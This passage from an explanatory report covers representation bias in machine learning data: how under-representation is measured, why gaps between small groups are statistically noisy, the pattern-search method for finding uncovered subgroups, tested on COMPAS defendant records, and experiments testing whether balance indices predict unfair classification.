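# Representation bias in training data: how it is measured, whether it predicts group error, and how dashboards show it

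## What representation bias is and how it is measured

Representation bias is a shortage of training examples from some part of the population that a machine learning model will serve. The model learns from past records, such as patients' files or labelled photographs, and its predictions tend to be worse for people or cases that appear in few of them. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 45% of the images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shankar and colleagues found in 2017 that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, such as "bridegroom", when the photographs came from countries like Pakistan or India. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses this case to illustrate representation bias, which it lists as one of six sources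 of harm in machine learning.

Different sources of bias need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects photographs of women until she has as many as she has of men, and the detector improves on women because it had lacked data on them. A co-worker has a model that rarely predicts women to be suitable job candidates, so he also collects more records of women, but his model does not improve. Its problem came from the human ratings it was trained on, which were a poor stand-in for actual qualification.

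### Variables, sub-categories and subgroups

The following invented example applies to all the measures below. A hospital has records of 900 past patients and wants to predict which patients will need to return within 30 days of discharge. The model's inputs, such as age, sex and severity of illness, are its *predictor variables*. A *sub-category* is one value or range of a single predictor variable, such as "aged 60 to 70". Severity has three sub-categories here, with 500 mild cases, 150 moderate and 250 severe.

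A *subgroup* is the set of records that share a sub-category or a combination of sub-categories. A subgroup defined by two or more variables, such as women who had a moderate illness, is an *intersectional subgroup*. Adding variables quickly shrinks these subgroups. If 60 of the 150 moderately ill patients are women, and ten of those women are over 80, the hospital has ten records from which to learn about that group.

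The *target variable* is the outcome the model predicts, which here is whether a patient returns. Suppose 180 of the 900 patients returned: 50 of the mild cases, 30 of the moderate and 100 of the severe.

### Selection bias and class imbalance

In statistics, selection bias arises when the way records are collected makes a dataset differ from the population. *Representation Bias in Data*, a 2023 review of the field by Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, gives the example of a study of illegal drug use among teenagers that reaches only high school students and so misses dropouts and the home-schooled. Selection bias often causes representation bias, but each can occur without the other.

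Suresh and Guttag give the example of a group that forms 5% of the population. A sample that matches the population will contain only 5% of such people, and a model trained on it will probably be less reliable for them. Shahbazi and colleagues give a similar example of pregnant patients in a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 60. Better random sampling does not help, because the group is small in the population itself. A team that deliberately gathers extra records until pregnant patients make up a fifth of the dataset may well fix the shortage, but its sample will no longer match the population.

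A learning algorithm searches for a function that minimises the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) over the distribution of the training data, P̂. Selection bias means that P̂ differs from the population's distribution, P. Representation bias means that P̂ yields too few examples from some region of the data, whether or not it matches P.

Class imbalance is a separate problem from representation bias. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) uses the term for a target variable whose examples fall mostly into one category. The hospital's data has this problem because 80% of its patients did not return, and it would still have it if each level of severity had 300 records. The two problems compound each other in small groups. Only 30 of the 150 moderate patients returned, so the model has only those 30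 records from which to learn what a returning moderate patient looks like.

### Equal shares, enough examples, or a match to the population

"Too few" needs a standard of comparison. Researchers use three, and they can disagree about the same data.

**Equal shares.** The *representation rate* of a sub-category is its count divided by the count of the largest sub-category of the same variable. In the hospital's data, the rates are 500/500 = 1.0 for mild cases, 150/500 = 0.3 for moderate and 250/500 = 0.5 for severe. Bhattacharya and colleagues use this definition. Shahbazi and colleagues instead define one rate for the whole variable, a level τ that the ratio between any two counts must reach. For severity, the highest τ the data can satisfy is 0.3, the lowest of the three rates above.

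The argument for equal shares is that an algorithm that minimises average loss weights each group by its number of records. Mild patients make up 56% of the hospital's data and moderate patients 17%, so a change to the model that hurts each moderate patient three times as much as it helps each mild patient still lowers the average loss. Equal counts would give the two groups equal weight. Balance indices measure how evenly records are spread across a variable's sub-categories, as a single number from 0 to 1.

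A *coverage threshold* is the minimum number of examples a subgroup must have to count as covered. If the hospital sets it at 200, mild and severe cases meet it and only moderate cases fall short. The reasoning is that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a pattern, however many the other groups have. The same check applies to combinations of variables, but the number of combinations quickly becomes very large.

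The right threshold is much less clear. Shahbazi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of about 30 examples, borrowed from the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve), and another of 20 to 50 examples for each minority group. They add that the right number depends on the application. Both rules come from statistics, where the aim is usually to estimate an average. A model that must learn how a dozen inputs interact within a group could easily need many more examples.

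Multiplying every count by ten gives 5,000 mild, 1,500 moderate and 2,500 severe patients. The representation rates are still 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, but every group now meets the coverage threshold. With only ten patients at each level of severity, every rate is 1.0, but every group falls far below the threshold. Shahbazi and colleagues compare the two measures on 1,000 records of men and women. A representation rate of 0.8 requires at least 445 women, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100. They conclude that the representation rate gives stronger guarantees but is harder to achieve. This holds for a dataset of that size but not for the one with ten patients per level.

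One can also compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of a reference population. The rationale is that a dataset should represent the people the model will be used on, so that the model's average performance in testing carries over to use.

Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, apply a measure of this type to synthetic medical records, which a generative model produces to imitate real ones. Their score, the log disparity, is the logarithm of the ratio of a subgroup's share of the synthetic data to its share of the real data. A score of zero means the two shares are equal. They call a subgroup adequately represented when the ratio is between 0.9 and about 1.11, under-represented between 0.8 and 0.9, highly under-represented below 0.8, and highly over-represented above 1.25.

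The hospital can borrow these bands. Suppose that 60% of the patients in its region are mild cases, 20% moderate and 20% severe.

| Severity | Records | Representation rate | Threshold of 200 | Share of records | Share of region's patients | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 1.0 | Covered | 55.6% | 60% | 0.93 |
| Moderate | 150 | 0.3 | Not covered | 16.7% | 20% | 0.83 |
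| Severe | 250 | 0.5 | Covered | 27.8% | 20% | 1.39 |

Moderate cases are poorly represented on every measure. The measures give different results for severe cases, which have half as many records as mild cases but are highly over-represented relative to the region. Equal shares would require more severe patients, even though the dataset already has too many to match the population.

The result of a comparison also depends on the reference chosen. Salarian and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients from one Boston hospital, in which 2.4% of patients are Asian. A synthetic copy with 2.4% Asian patients would therefore score zero, a perfect match, regardless of the country's make-up or the number of records a model needs. They also used a coverage threshold to find groups that were scarce in the real data. They tried 100, 150 and 200, chose 150, and generated extra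 records for every combination of sex, race and age that fell below it. With MedGAN, one of their three generators, the number of highly under-represented combinations in the final synthetic data fell from 25 to 12. They left the effect on model accuracy for later work.

A shortage of records does not always do harm. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment, adapted from Asudeh and colleagues, in which classifiers learned to tell whether a point lay inside the outline of a cat. When the researchers deleted the training points around one ear, the classifiers drew the outline straight across the gap and wrongly placed up to 54% of the cat's points in that patch outside the cat, compared with less than 5% overall. Deleting a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%. Missing data does harm when the model cannot fill in the region from the surrounding data, and counting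 records does not show whether it can.

European law does not specify which benchmark to use. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as amended and published on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently representative" and have "appropriate statistical properties". It sets no minimum count, ratio or tolerance. Its wording mostly suggests a population match, since the data must suit the groups on whom the provider intends to use the system, and the place and setting of that use. But providers must also identify relevant gaps in their data, which sounds more like coverage. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in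 the regulated products covered by Annex I. Technical standards could still supply figures, but according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

### Measuring error group by group

To find out whether a shortage has done harm, analysts compare the model's errors across groups on a test set, which consists of records that the developers kept out of training. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of a group's records that the model predicts correctly. The *true positive rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the model correctly flags, such as the share of patients flagged among those who did return. The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the model flags by mistake.

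A *performance gap* is the difference between two subgroups on any such measure. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of how audits of clinical models fail, uses the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

The choice of measure can create or hide a gap between groups. Accuracy depends on how common the outcome is within each group, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) notes, while sensitivity and the false positive rate do not. Suppose the hospital's model flags 60% of patients who return and 10% of those who don't, at every level of severity. Among mild cases, of whom 10% return, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 87%. Among severe cases, of whom 40% return, it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 78%. Accuracy differs by nine points even though the model's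 sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both groups. A model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate on mild cases but would miss every patient who returns.

The most important rate to watch depends on what happens after a prediction. For readmission, Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases, because a high-risk patient whom the model overlooks goes home without extra support. A false alarm mostly wastes nurses' and case managers' time.

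### The noise in small groups

Developers usually split one dataset into training and test records, so a group that is scarce in training is scarce in testing too. If the hospital sets aside 30% of its 900 records at random, it will have about 45 moderate patients on whom to measure the model's error, so the estimate will be rough. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy of p, measured on n records, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% accuracy and 44 records, the margin is about 10.5 percentage points either way. With 4,400 records, a hundred times as many, it is only ten times smaller, at about 1 point.

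Estimates of true positive rates are less precise because, as Roy and colleagues stress, they use only the positives. If 20% of the 44 moderate patients returned, the hospital has about nine people for estimating the share it catches. At a true positive rate of 60%, the same formula gives a margin of about 32 percentage points.

The formula, which gives what statisticians call a Wald interval, becomes unreliable with numbers this small. In simulations of gaps between two clinical models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found substantial miscalibration in small subgroups and closer agreement from about 200 records upwards. Wilson's score interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses for each subgroup, is more reliable. For 85% accuracy on 44 records, it runs from about 72% to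 93%, compared with 74% to 96% for the Wald interval.

Sampling noise makes the accuracy gap between two groups look larger, on average, when an analyst reports only the gap's size. Suppose one group has 44 test records, another has 4,400, and the model's true accuracy is 85% on both. The measured difference will be positive on some test sets and negative on others, so over many test sets it will average out to about zero. If the analyst drops the sign, the differences no longer cancel. Their standard deviation is about 5.4 points, and their average absolute size is about 0.8 times that, so an audit would report a gap of roughly 4 points on average even though the model is equally accurate on both groups.

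Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising gaps over many groups, including the difference between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean. All six overstate the true disparity. They showed that the expected measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' estimates. Small groups inflate the total most because they have large standard errors. In simulations that divided 5,000 people equally among groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when its performance varies equally across both.

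The error in the variance has a known size, so researchers can subtract it. Uncertainty ranges need a further correction when they are calculated with the bootstrap, a common method that redraws records at random from the data many times and recalculates the measure each time. The redrawing adds noise of its own, and Lum and colleagues subtract both this noise and the original error. In their simulations with 100 groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in at most 15% of runs, and in none when the groups' true performance was equal. Intervals with both corrections contained it in at least 93% of runs.

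The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset, a set of 48,842 census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or around 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated definite differences in true positive rate by age and by race, but the corrected intervals included zero.

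Noise in small groups can hide real gaps as well as create false ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a simulation with a built-in gap of 0.15, which a statistical test detected in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how extreme a model's decisions about the group must be for a test to detect a disparity. If the group has only a few members, even the most extreme result may not be enough.

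Auditors who test many subgroups also risk finding gaps that are due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 40 comparisons will produce about two false alarms if no real gaps exist. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each gap as the number of comparisons rises. This makes real gaps in small groups even harder to confirm.

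A finding of "no significant gap" is therefore ambiguous. Roy and colleagues point out that the result looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group was too small for the test to detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors publish subgroup counts and confidence intervals beside every gap, along with the smallest gap the test could have detected, and treat an unconfirmed gap in a small group as unresolved. For the hospital's 44 moderate patients, compared with a group of 4,400, a measured accuracy gap would have to exceed about 10.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

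## Combinations of attributes missing from a criminal justice dataset

A dataset can have many records for every sub-category but almost none for some combinations of them. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a method for finding such combinations and tried it on records of criminal defendants. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had published the records as part of its investigation into racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to re-offend.

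The dataset describes 6,889 people. Asudeh and colleagues examined four variables: sex, age in four bands, race in four categories and marital status in seven. They set the coverage threshold at 10 records. Each of the 17 sub-categories met it on its own, but only two people were both Hispanic and widowed.

### How a combination can be nearly empty

The invented hospital from the previous section can have the same problem. Suppose its 900 patients divide by age and severity as follows.

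| Age | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 170 | 28 | 2 | 200 |
| 40 to 80 | 250 | 97 | 153 | 500 |
| Over 80 | 80 | 25 | 95 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 150 | 250 | 900 |

The smallest total for any age band or severity level is 150 patients, well above the threshold of 10. But the hospital has only two severely ill patients under 40. An analyst who looked only at the totals would miss this, because many different sets of counts for the combinations of age and severity add up to the same totals.

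Some combinations have few records because the variables are related. Young people, for example, are seldom severely ill or widowed. The number of combinations also limits how many records each can have. The four COMPAS variables have 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 full combinations, so each would contain only about 31 people even if the records were spread equally.

### Patterns and maximal uncovered patterns

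Asudeh and colleagues describe each subgroup by a *pattern*, a string with one position per variable. Each position holds either a value or an X, which means "any value". In the COMPAS data, the order is sex, age, race and marital status. Race 2 is Hispanic and marital status 3 is widowed, so the pattern for widowed Hispanics of any sex and age is XX23. A pattern's *level* is the number of positions that hold a value, so XX23 has level 2.

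Replacing one value in a pattern with an X gives a *parent* of that pattern. XX23 has two parents, XX2X (all Hispanics) and XXX3 (all widowed people). Replacing an X with a value gives a *child*, such as 1X23 (widowed Hispanic women). XX23 has six children, two from specifying sex and four from specifying age.

Adding conditions to a pattern can't raise its count, because every record that matches a child also matches its parent. If the dataset has two widowed Hispanics, it can't have more than two widowed Hispanic women. So when a pattern falls below the threshold, all the more specific patterns beneath it do too. XX23 has 14 of these, and listing them would give an analyst no new information.

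A *maximal uncovered pattern* falls below the threshold although all of its parents meet it. It is the most general description of a gap. XX23 qualifies because the dataset has at least 10 Hispanic people and at least 10 widowed people.

Each variable in a pattern can be one of its values or X, so the total number of patterns is the product, over all the variables, of the number of values plus one. The COMPAS variables give 3 × 5 × 5 × 8 = 600 patterns. Each additional yes/no variable triples the total, so three such variables give 27 patterns, ten give 59,049, and 15 give about 14 million. Ten variables with five values each give about 60 million.

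Maximal uncovered patterns are usually far fewer than all uncovered patterns, but there can still be too many for a person to read. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage* reports another test, on 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 variables and a threshold of 50. It found 3,880 maximal uncovered patterns, including one at level 1, 38 at level 2, 281 at level 3 and a peak of 1,014 at level 6.

### Searching without counting every pattern

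The obvious method is to count the records that match each pattern, list the uncovered patterns and remove any that have an uncovered parent. This method never finished within the time limit in Asudeh and colleagues' speed tests on Airbnb and diamond-catalogue data. Their three search algorithms do less work by relying on the fact that a pattern's count can't rise when another attribute is specified.

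The simplest of these, Pattern-Breaker, starts from the most general pattern and works down one level at a time. The paper illustrates the problem with three yes/no variables and five records: 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001. The walk-through below uses a threshold of 2 instead of the paper's 1 to show more of the algorithm.

1. The algorithm counts XXX, which all five records match. It meets the threshold, so the algorithm generates its six children.
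2. At level 1, five of the six patterns have at least two records. No record has a 1 in the first position, so 1XX is a maximal uncovered pattern, and the algorithm generates no children from it.
3. The five covered patterns produce the candidates for level 2. A pattern such as 00X could come from either 0XX or X0X. To avoid generating it twice, the algorithm fills in only the positions to the right of the last specified value, so 00X comes from 0XX alone.
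4. Of the eight candidates at level 2, three have a single record each: X00, X10 and X11. Their parents are all covered, so these three are also maximal.
5. Four candidates remain at level 3. Before counting each one, the algorithm checks its parents. It drops 000, 010 and 011 because each has an uncovered parent, and counts only 001, which has two records.

| Level | Patterns counted, with number of records | Patterns never counted |
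|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXX (5) | None |
| 1 | 0XX (5), **1XX (0)**, X0X (3), X1X (2), XX0 (2), XX1 (3) | None |
| 2 | 00X (3), 01X (2), 0X0 (2), 0X1 (3), **X00 (1)**, X01 (2), **X10 (1)**, **X11 (1)** | 10X, 11X, 1X0, 1X1 |
| 3 | 001 (2) | 000, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 |

Pattern-Breaker counts 16 of the 27 patterns and finds four maximal uncovered ones, shown in bold. It skips more patterns when the uncovered ones are general, because an uncovered pattern near the top rules out more patterns below it. When most patterns are covered, it has to go through nearly all of them before it reaches an uncovered one.

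Pattern-Combiner works in the opposite direction, counting only the full combinations and getting every other count by addition. For example, the count for 1XX is the sum of the counts for 1X0 and 1X1. Pattern-Combiner is slow when most patterns are uncovered.

The third algorithm, DeepDiver, follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs to the most general uncovered pattern above it. In the example, it might go from XXX to X0X to 10X, which has no records, and then climb to 1XX. It can then rule out everything above and below 1XX, since no pattern above or below a maximal uncovered pattern can be maximal.

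On a million Airbnb listings with 15 variables, DeepDiver roughly matched or beat the faster of the other two algorithms at every threshold. All three finished in under two minutes with up to 17 variables. Any algorithm's running time can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns it must list can grow that way. Asudeh and colleagues constructed a type of dataset that has 184,776 of these patterns with only 20 records and 20 yes/no variables. An analyst who needs only the gaps involving a few variables can stop the search early. With 35 variables, DeepDiver found all the gaps involving one or two variables in about 10 seconds.

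These algorithms assume that all the variables are in one table. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a 2020 extension by Lin and colleagues for databases whose variables are in several tables, where each count requires joining the tables. The extension uses sampling to save time, since the search depends only on whether a count reaches the threshold.

### The gaps in the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data has 65 maximal uncovered patterns at the threshold of 10, with 19 at level 2, 23 at level 3 and 23 at level 4. The four variables allow 102 combinations of two sub-categories (level 2), and nearly a fifth of these have fewer than 10 people.

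Both widowed Hispanic people in the dataset had offended several times. A model that fitted these two records closely would rate every widowed Hispanic person as likely to re-offend. Asudeh and colleagues think a model would be more likely to generalise from other people. That works only if widowed Hispanic people resemble those others, and two records are too few to tell whether they do.

### Withholding Hispanic women from training

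Asudeh and colleagues created a gap in the data to test whether it leads to errors. They chose Hispanic women. The dataset has 100 of them, which was enough to test the effect of adding records, and few enough that removing them would barely change the size of the training set.

The researchers set aside 20 of the women at random as a test set. They then trained a decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of rules to the inputs, on everyone outside the group plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining women. The tree used the same four variables to predict whether a person had re-offended, which they derived from the person's number of prior offences.

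Overall accuracy was 76% at all five steps. With no Hispanic women in the training data, accuracy on the 20 Hispanic women in the test set was below 50%, worse than chance. That accuracy rose as the researchers added Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40.

Hispanic women make up 1.5% of the dataset, so if accuracy for them fell by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no sign of a problem.

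The test set was very small, however. Accuracy below 50% means the model was right about at most nine of the 20 women. The Wilson interval for nine out of 20 is about 26% to 66%, which excludes the overall accuracy of 76%, so the gap at the first step is probably real. The shape of the curve is much less certain, because each woman counts for five percentage points and one or two changed predictions could shift where the curve seems to flatten.

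The researchers also removed every training record for women of "other races" and for men of "other races", so the two groups would have the same coverage. Accuracy fell to 39% on the women and 59% on the men. Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men being more similar to the people who remained in the data.

### Choosing the threshold

Asudeh and colleagues took the flattening at around 40 women as a sign that 40 could be a good coverage threshold, and noted that it was close to the statistical rule of thumb of 30. But they had used a threshold of 10 to search the same data. Thresholds in related work vary just as widely. *Chameleon* (2024), which uses generative models to create extra data for under-covered groups, gives 50 as an example, and *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) uses 200 in a medical example.

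The choice of threshold changes which gaps appear. At a threshold of 10, the hospital's table has one gap, severely ill patients under 40. At 30 it has three, because moderately ill patients under 40 and those over 80 also fall short. At 160 there are too few moderately ill patients overall, so their combinations with age drop off the list of maximal patterns. A higher threshold can therefore shorten the list even though more groups fall below it.

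According to *Explanatory Debiasing*, developers usually set the threshold by checking for over-fitting, where a model memorises its few examples and fails on new ones, or under-fitting, where it misses the pattern. The COMPAS experiment takes a similar approach, training on more and more of a group's records to see where the gains shrink. This requires a group with plenty of records. It can't be done for the two widowed Hispanics, so a developer has to borrow a threshold from a larger group, which may be easier or harder to learn. Asudeh and colleagues apply one threshold to every combination and leave better ways of setting it to future work.

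### Continuous variables

Patterns require variables with a limited number of values, so the researchers grouped ages into bands such as 20 to 39. The boundaries are arbitrary, and a 39-year-old counts towards the coverage of 20-year-olds but not of 40-year-olds. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each.

In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) measure coverage without grouping values into bands. They rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 and treat each possible case as a point in space. A point is covered if at least *k* training records lie within a chosen radius, ρ, of it. Points that fail this test form the uncovered region. The model's users can then get a warning when a new case falls in that region.

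An algorithm can map the uncovered region exactly when there are two variables, but this becomes impractical with more. The researchers instead draw random points, label each as covered or uncovered, and train a classifier to tell them apart. They double the number of points until the classifier's error on a separate set of points falls to a chosen threshold, 1% by default. A decision tree then turns the result into readable ranges, such as an age range combined with a blood sugar range.

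With this method, the analyst chooses *k* and ρ instead of bands. The researchers suggest the usual 30 or so for *k*. For ρ, one of their suggestions is to take the volume that would hold *k* records if all *n* records were evenly spread, and enlarge it by a factor *c*, such as 2. With two variables this gives ρ = √(*ck*/π*n*). For 900 patients, *k* = 30 and *c* = 2, the radius is about 0.15, or 15 years on an age scale from 0 to 100. Adding variables increases the radius, which loosens the standard for similarity. With five variables the corresponding formula gives about 0.42, so a patient 40 years older could count as similar.

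They also suggest adjusting ρ until a fixed share of the space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This finds the most thinly covered region in any dataset, but it flags that share of the space however good the data is.

In one test, the researchers trained models to predict the altitude of Danish roads from longitude and latitude, after removing all the training records from a patch they chose because its altitude varied a lot. The mean squared error was close to zero overall but 714.8 in the patch. The error in the patch fell to 29 when they put the records back. A gap in flat terrain would probably have raised the error much less, like the gap far from the cat's outline.

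### Deciding which gaps matter

Someone has to use their judgement to choose the variables and their categories before the search starts. "Other races" passed the threshold in the COMPAS data, but the category combines several groups, some of which could have very few members.

Afterwards, someone has to remove combinations that can't occur, such as pregnant men. Asudeh and colleagues have an expert write these exclusions as rules. For COMPAS, they excluded any combination with an unknown marital status, which is a missing entry, and any with people under 20 who were not single. The second rule is more debatable, since some teenagers marry and a model might have to score one.

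The remaining gaps need ranking. Asudeh and colleagues give priority to patterns with few conditions, arguing that a shortage of black men is worse than a shortage of single black men over 60. This is a sensible starting point, but the number of conditions is only a rough guide to how many people a gap affects. Widowed teenagers, a group defined by two conditions, are very rare, while a group defined by three common characteristics could include thousands of people. The number of conditions also doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

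Once the expert has chosen a level down to which every pattern should be covered, a further algorithm picks which records to collect. One new record can help to fill several gaps, so the algorithm repeatedly chooses the combination that matches the most unfilled patterns. Finding the smallest possible collection is computationally hard, and this shortcut gives a good approximation. For two-variable gaps in the COMPAS data, it proposed five profiles:

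- people over 60 of other races who are widowed
- Hispanics aged 20 to 40 who are widowed
- people over 60 with a "significant other"
- divorced people of other races
- widowed people of other races

Adding eight widowed Hispanics aged 20 to 40 to the dataset would bring that pattern up to the threshold of 10, but older widowed Hispanics could remain a gap at level 3.

Collecting more records is not always possible. According to PulseAugur's *New framework tackles intersectional bias in machine learning models*, Scarone, Viola and Miller proposed a method in 2026 that modifies a dataset to reduce bias while requiring enough records in every subgroup, including intersectional ones. They formulate this as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with whole-number answers, so that a developer can weigh the reduction in bias against the amount of data that has to change.

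All these methods need columns that identify the groups, and many datasets leave out race or sex for privacy. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2024) describes a way to search for poorly covered groups without those columns. The method combines the available variables into a single score, such as a weighted sum of height and salary, and searches for weights that make the scores highly skewed, with most records bunched together and a few in a long tail. The measure of skew is three times the difference between the mean and the median, divided by the standard deviation. If the model's error in the tail exceeds its average error by a set amount, the method passes the tail's misclassified records to a person, who judges whether they belong to a real social group.

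In an invented example of basketball players, the tail of a score built from height and salary is mostly women, although the data has no column for sex. On Chicago crime records, the method identified the city's North Side as both under-represented and poorly predicted, and one of the tails it found was mostly white people. An audit that checked only the groups its designers expected to be under-represented could easily have missed that tail.

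## Balance indices tested as predictors of unfair classification

A search for uncovered patterns can return thousands of gaps for an analyst to read. A balance index summarizes each variable in one number that anyone can calculate from a list of counts. Mariachiara Mecati, Antonio Vetrò, Marco Torchiano and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy ran a series of experiments to test whether this number can predict unfair output.

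In *A Study on Data Imbalance*, a doctoral thesis covering the series, Mecati (2023) treats low balance as a risk factor. A low score should lead people to look more closely at the data and its planned use, but Mecati does not propose using it to trigger automatic correction.

### The four indices and why they disagree

In the formulas below, *m* is the number of sub-categories and *f* is the share of records in each. The last column shows the results for the invented hospital's 500 mild, 150 moderate and 250 severe patients.

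| Index | Formula | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | *m*/(*m* − 1) × (1 − Σ*f*²) | 0.88 |
| Shannon | −Σ(*f* ln *f*) / ln *m* | 0.89 |
| Simpson | (1/Σ*f*² − 1) / (*m* − 1) | 0.71 |
| Imbalance ratio | smallest *f* / largest *f* | 0.30 |

The Gini index is the chance that two records drawn at random belong to different sub-categories, divided by what that chance would be if the sub-categories were equal in size. For the hospital, the chance is 1 − (0.556² + 0.167² + 0.278²) = 0.586. With three equal sub-categories it would be 0.667, so the index is 0.586 / 0.667 = 0.88.

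The Simpson index is the reciprocal of the same sum of squares, 1/0.414 = 2.42. By this measure, the hospital's data is as varied as a dataset with 2.42 equal groups. Rescaled so that one group scores 0 and three equal groups score 1, the index is 0.71. For a given number of sub-categories, Gini and Simpson always rank datasets in the same order, but Simpson scores are lower unless the data is perfectly balanced or all in one group.

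The Shannon index is the entropy of the shares divided by its maximum. Entropy here measures the uncertainty about the severity of a randomly picked patient. The imbalance ratio depends only on the largest and smallest groups and equals the lowest representation rate.

A small group has little effect on the Gini and Shannon indices because they are calculated from all the records. If a variable has eight groups, seven of equal size and one empty, the Gini index is 0.98, Shannon 0.94 and Simpson 0.86, even though a model would have no examples of the eighth group. The imbalance ratio is 0, but it would also be 0 if six of the eight groups were empty.

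Mecati and her colleagues used their own judgement to label 23 invented distributions as balanced, imbalanced or uncertain, then compared the indices with these labels. With cut-offs at one third and two thirds for every index, the imbalance ratio agreed with the labels 88% of the time, Simpson 67%, and Gini and Shannon 58% each. A score of 0.6 can therefore indicate quite different degrees of balance on different indices.

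Like representation rates, none of the four depends on how many records there are.

### The first tests

The team first looked at 30 protected attributes in seven real datasets, including the COMPAS records. Protected attributes are characteristics on which EU law prohibits discrimination, such as sex and ethnic origin. The team compared the balance of each attribute with the gaps between its groups in a model's predictions. If balance is a useful warning, attributes with lower balance should have larger gaps, which would give a negative correlation.

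The correlations between the balance indices and unfair classification were mostly negative. For gaps in true positive rate, they ranged from −0.47 for the Gini index to −0.67 for the imbalance ratio. For gaps in false positive rate, they ranged from 0.01 to −0.29.

However, this test compares very different attributes. Sex in a dataset of maths students had an imbalance ratio of 0.95 and almost no gap in true positive rate, while native country in a census dataset had an imbalance ratio of 0 and a gap of 45 percentage points. Sex has two sub-categories and native country has 42, some of them very small, so balance is only one of several possible reasons for the difference in gaps.

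To isolate the effect of balance, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022), in *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, varied the share of men and women in each of five datasets. They resampled the records, copying some and dropping others, so that the rarer sex made up between 1% and 50% of the data. This produced 4,500 datasets, each with as many rows as its original. They trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on each.

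Gaps were generally larger when balance was very low. The researchers suggested that a Shannon index below 0.5, Gini below 0.4, Simpson below 0.3 or imbalance ratio below 0.15 indicates a relevant risk. For an attribute with two sub-categories, these thresholds are almost equivalent, because all four indices rise with the share of the smaller group and the thresholds correspond to shares of between 11% and 13%.

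The link between balance indices and unfair classification was much weaker in the two largest datasets, which cover about 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan and 32,561 people in a US census. It was absent for three of the five gaps the researchers measured. The other three datasets had between 395 and 1,000 records.

Mecati also reports a test on an attribute with more than two sub-categories, the education of the Taiwanese clients. In 2,500 altered versions of the data, the correlations were between −0.02 and −0.10. Changing which education level was rare left the balance scores the same but changed the gaps. A balance index can't show whether the rare group resembles the others, and that resemblance made a large difference in the COMPAS experiment with men and women of "other races". As balance fell, the gaps varied much more, but their average hardly changed.

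### The search for a threshold

In the largest of the experiments, *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*, Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022) tried to find a level of balance above which a model is likely to be fair. Their eight classification tasks, drawn from seven datasets, included predicting credit default, students' final grades, heart disease and cannabis use.

For each task, they altered the balance of sex and of one attribute with more sub-categories, such as education or ethnicity. Sex had nine levels of balance, each with 50 random draws, which gave 8 × 9 × 50 = 3,600 datasets. For the other attributes they used five types of distribution:

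- all groups equal
- half the groups 10% above an equal share and half 10% below
- one group empty and the rest equal
- half the groups nine times as large as the other half
- each group twice the size of the one before

They also varied which groups were large and which were small, giving four versions of every distribution except the first. That made 17 versions in total, and 8 × 17 × 50 = 6,800 datasets.

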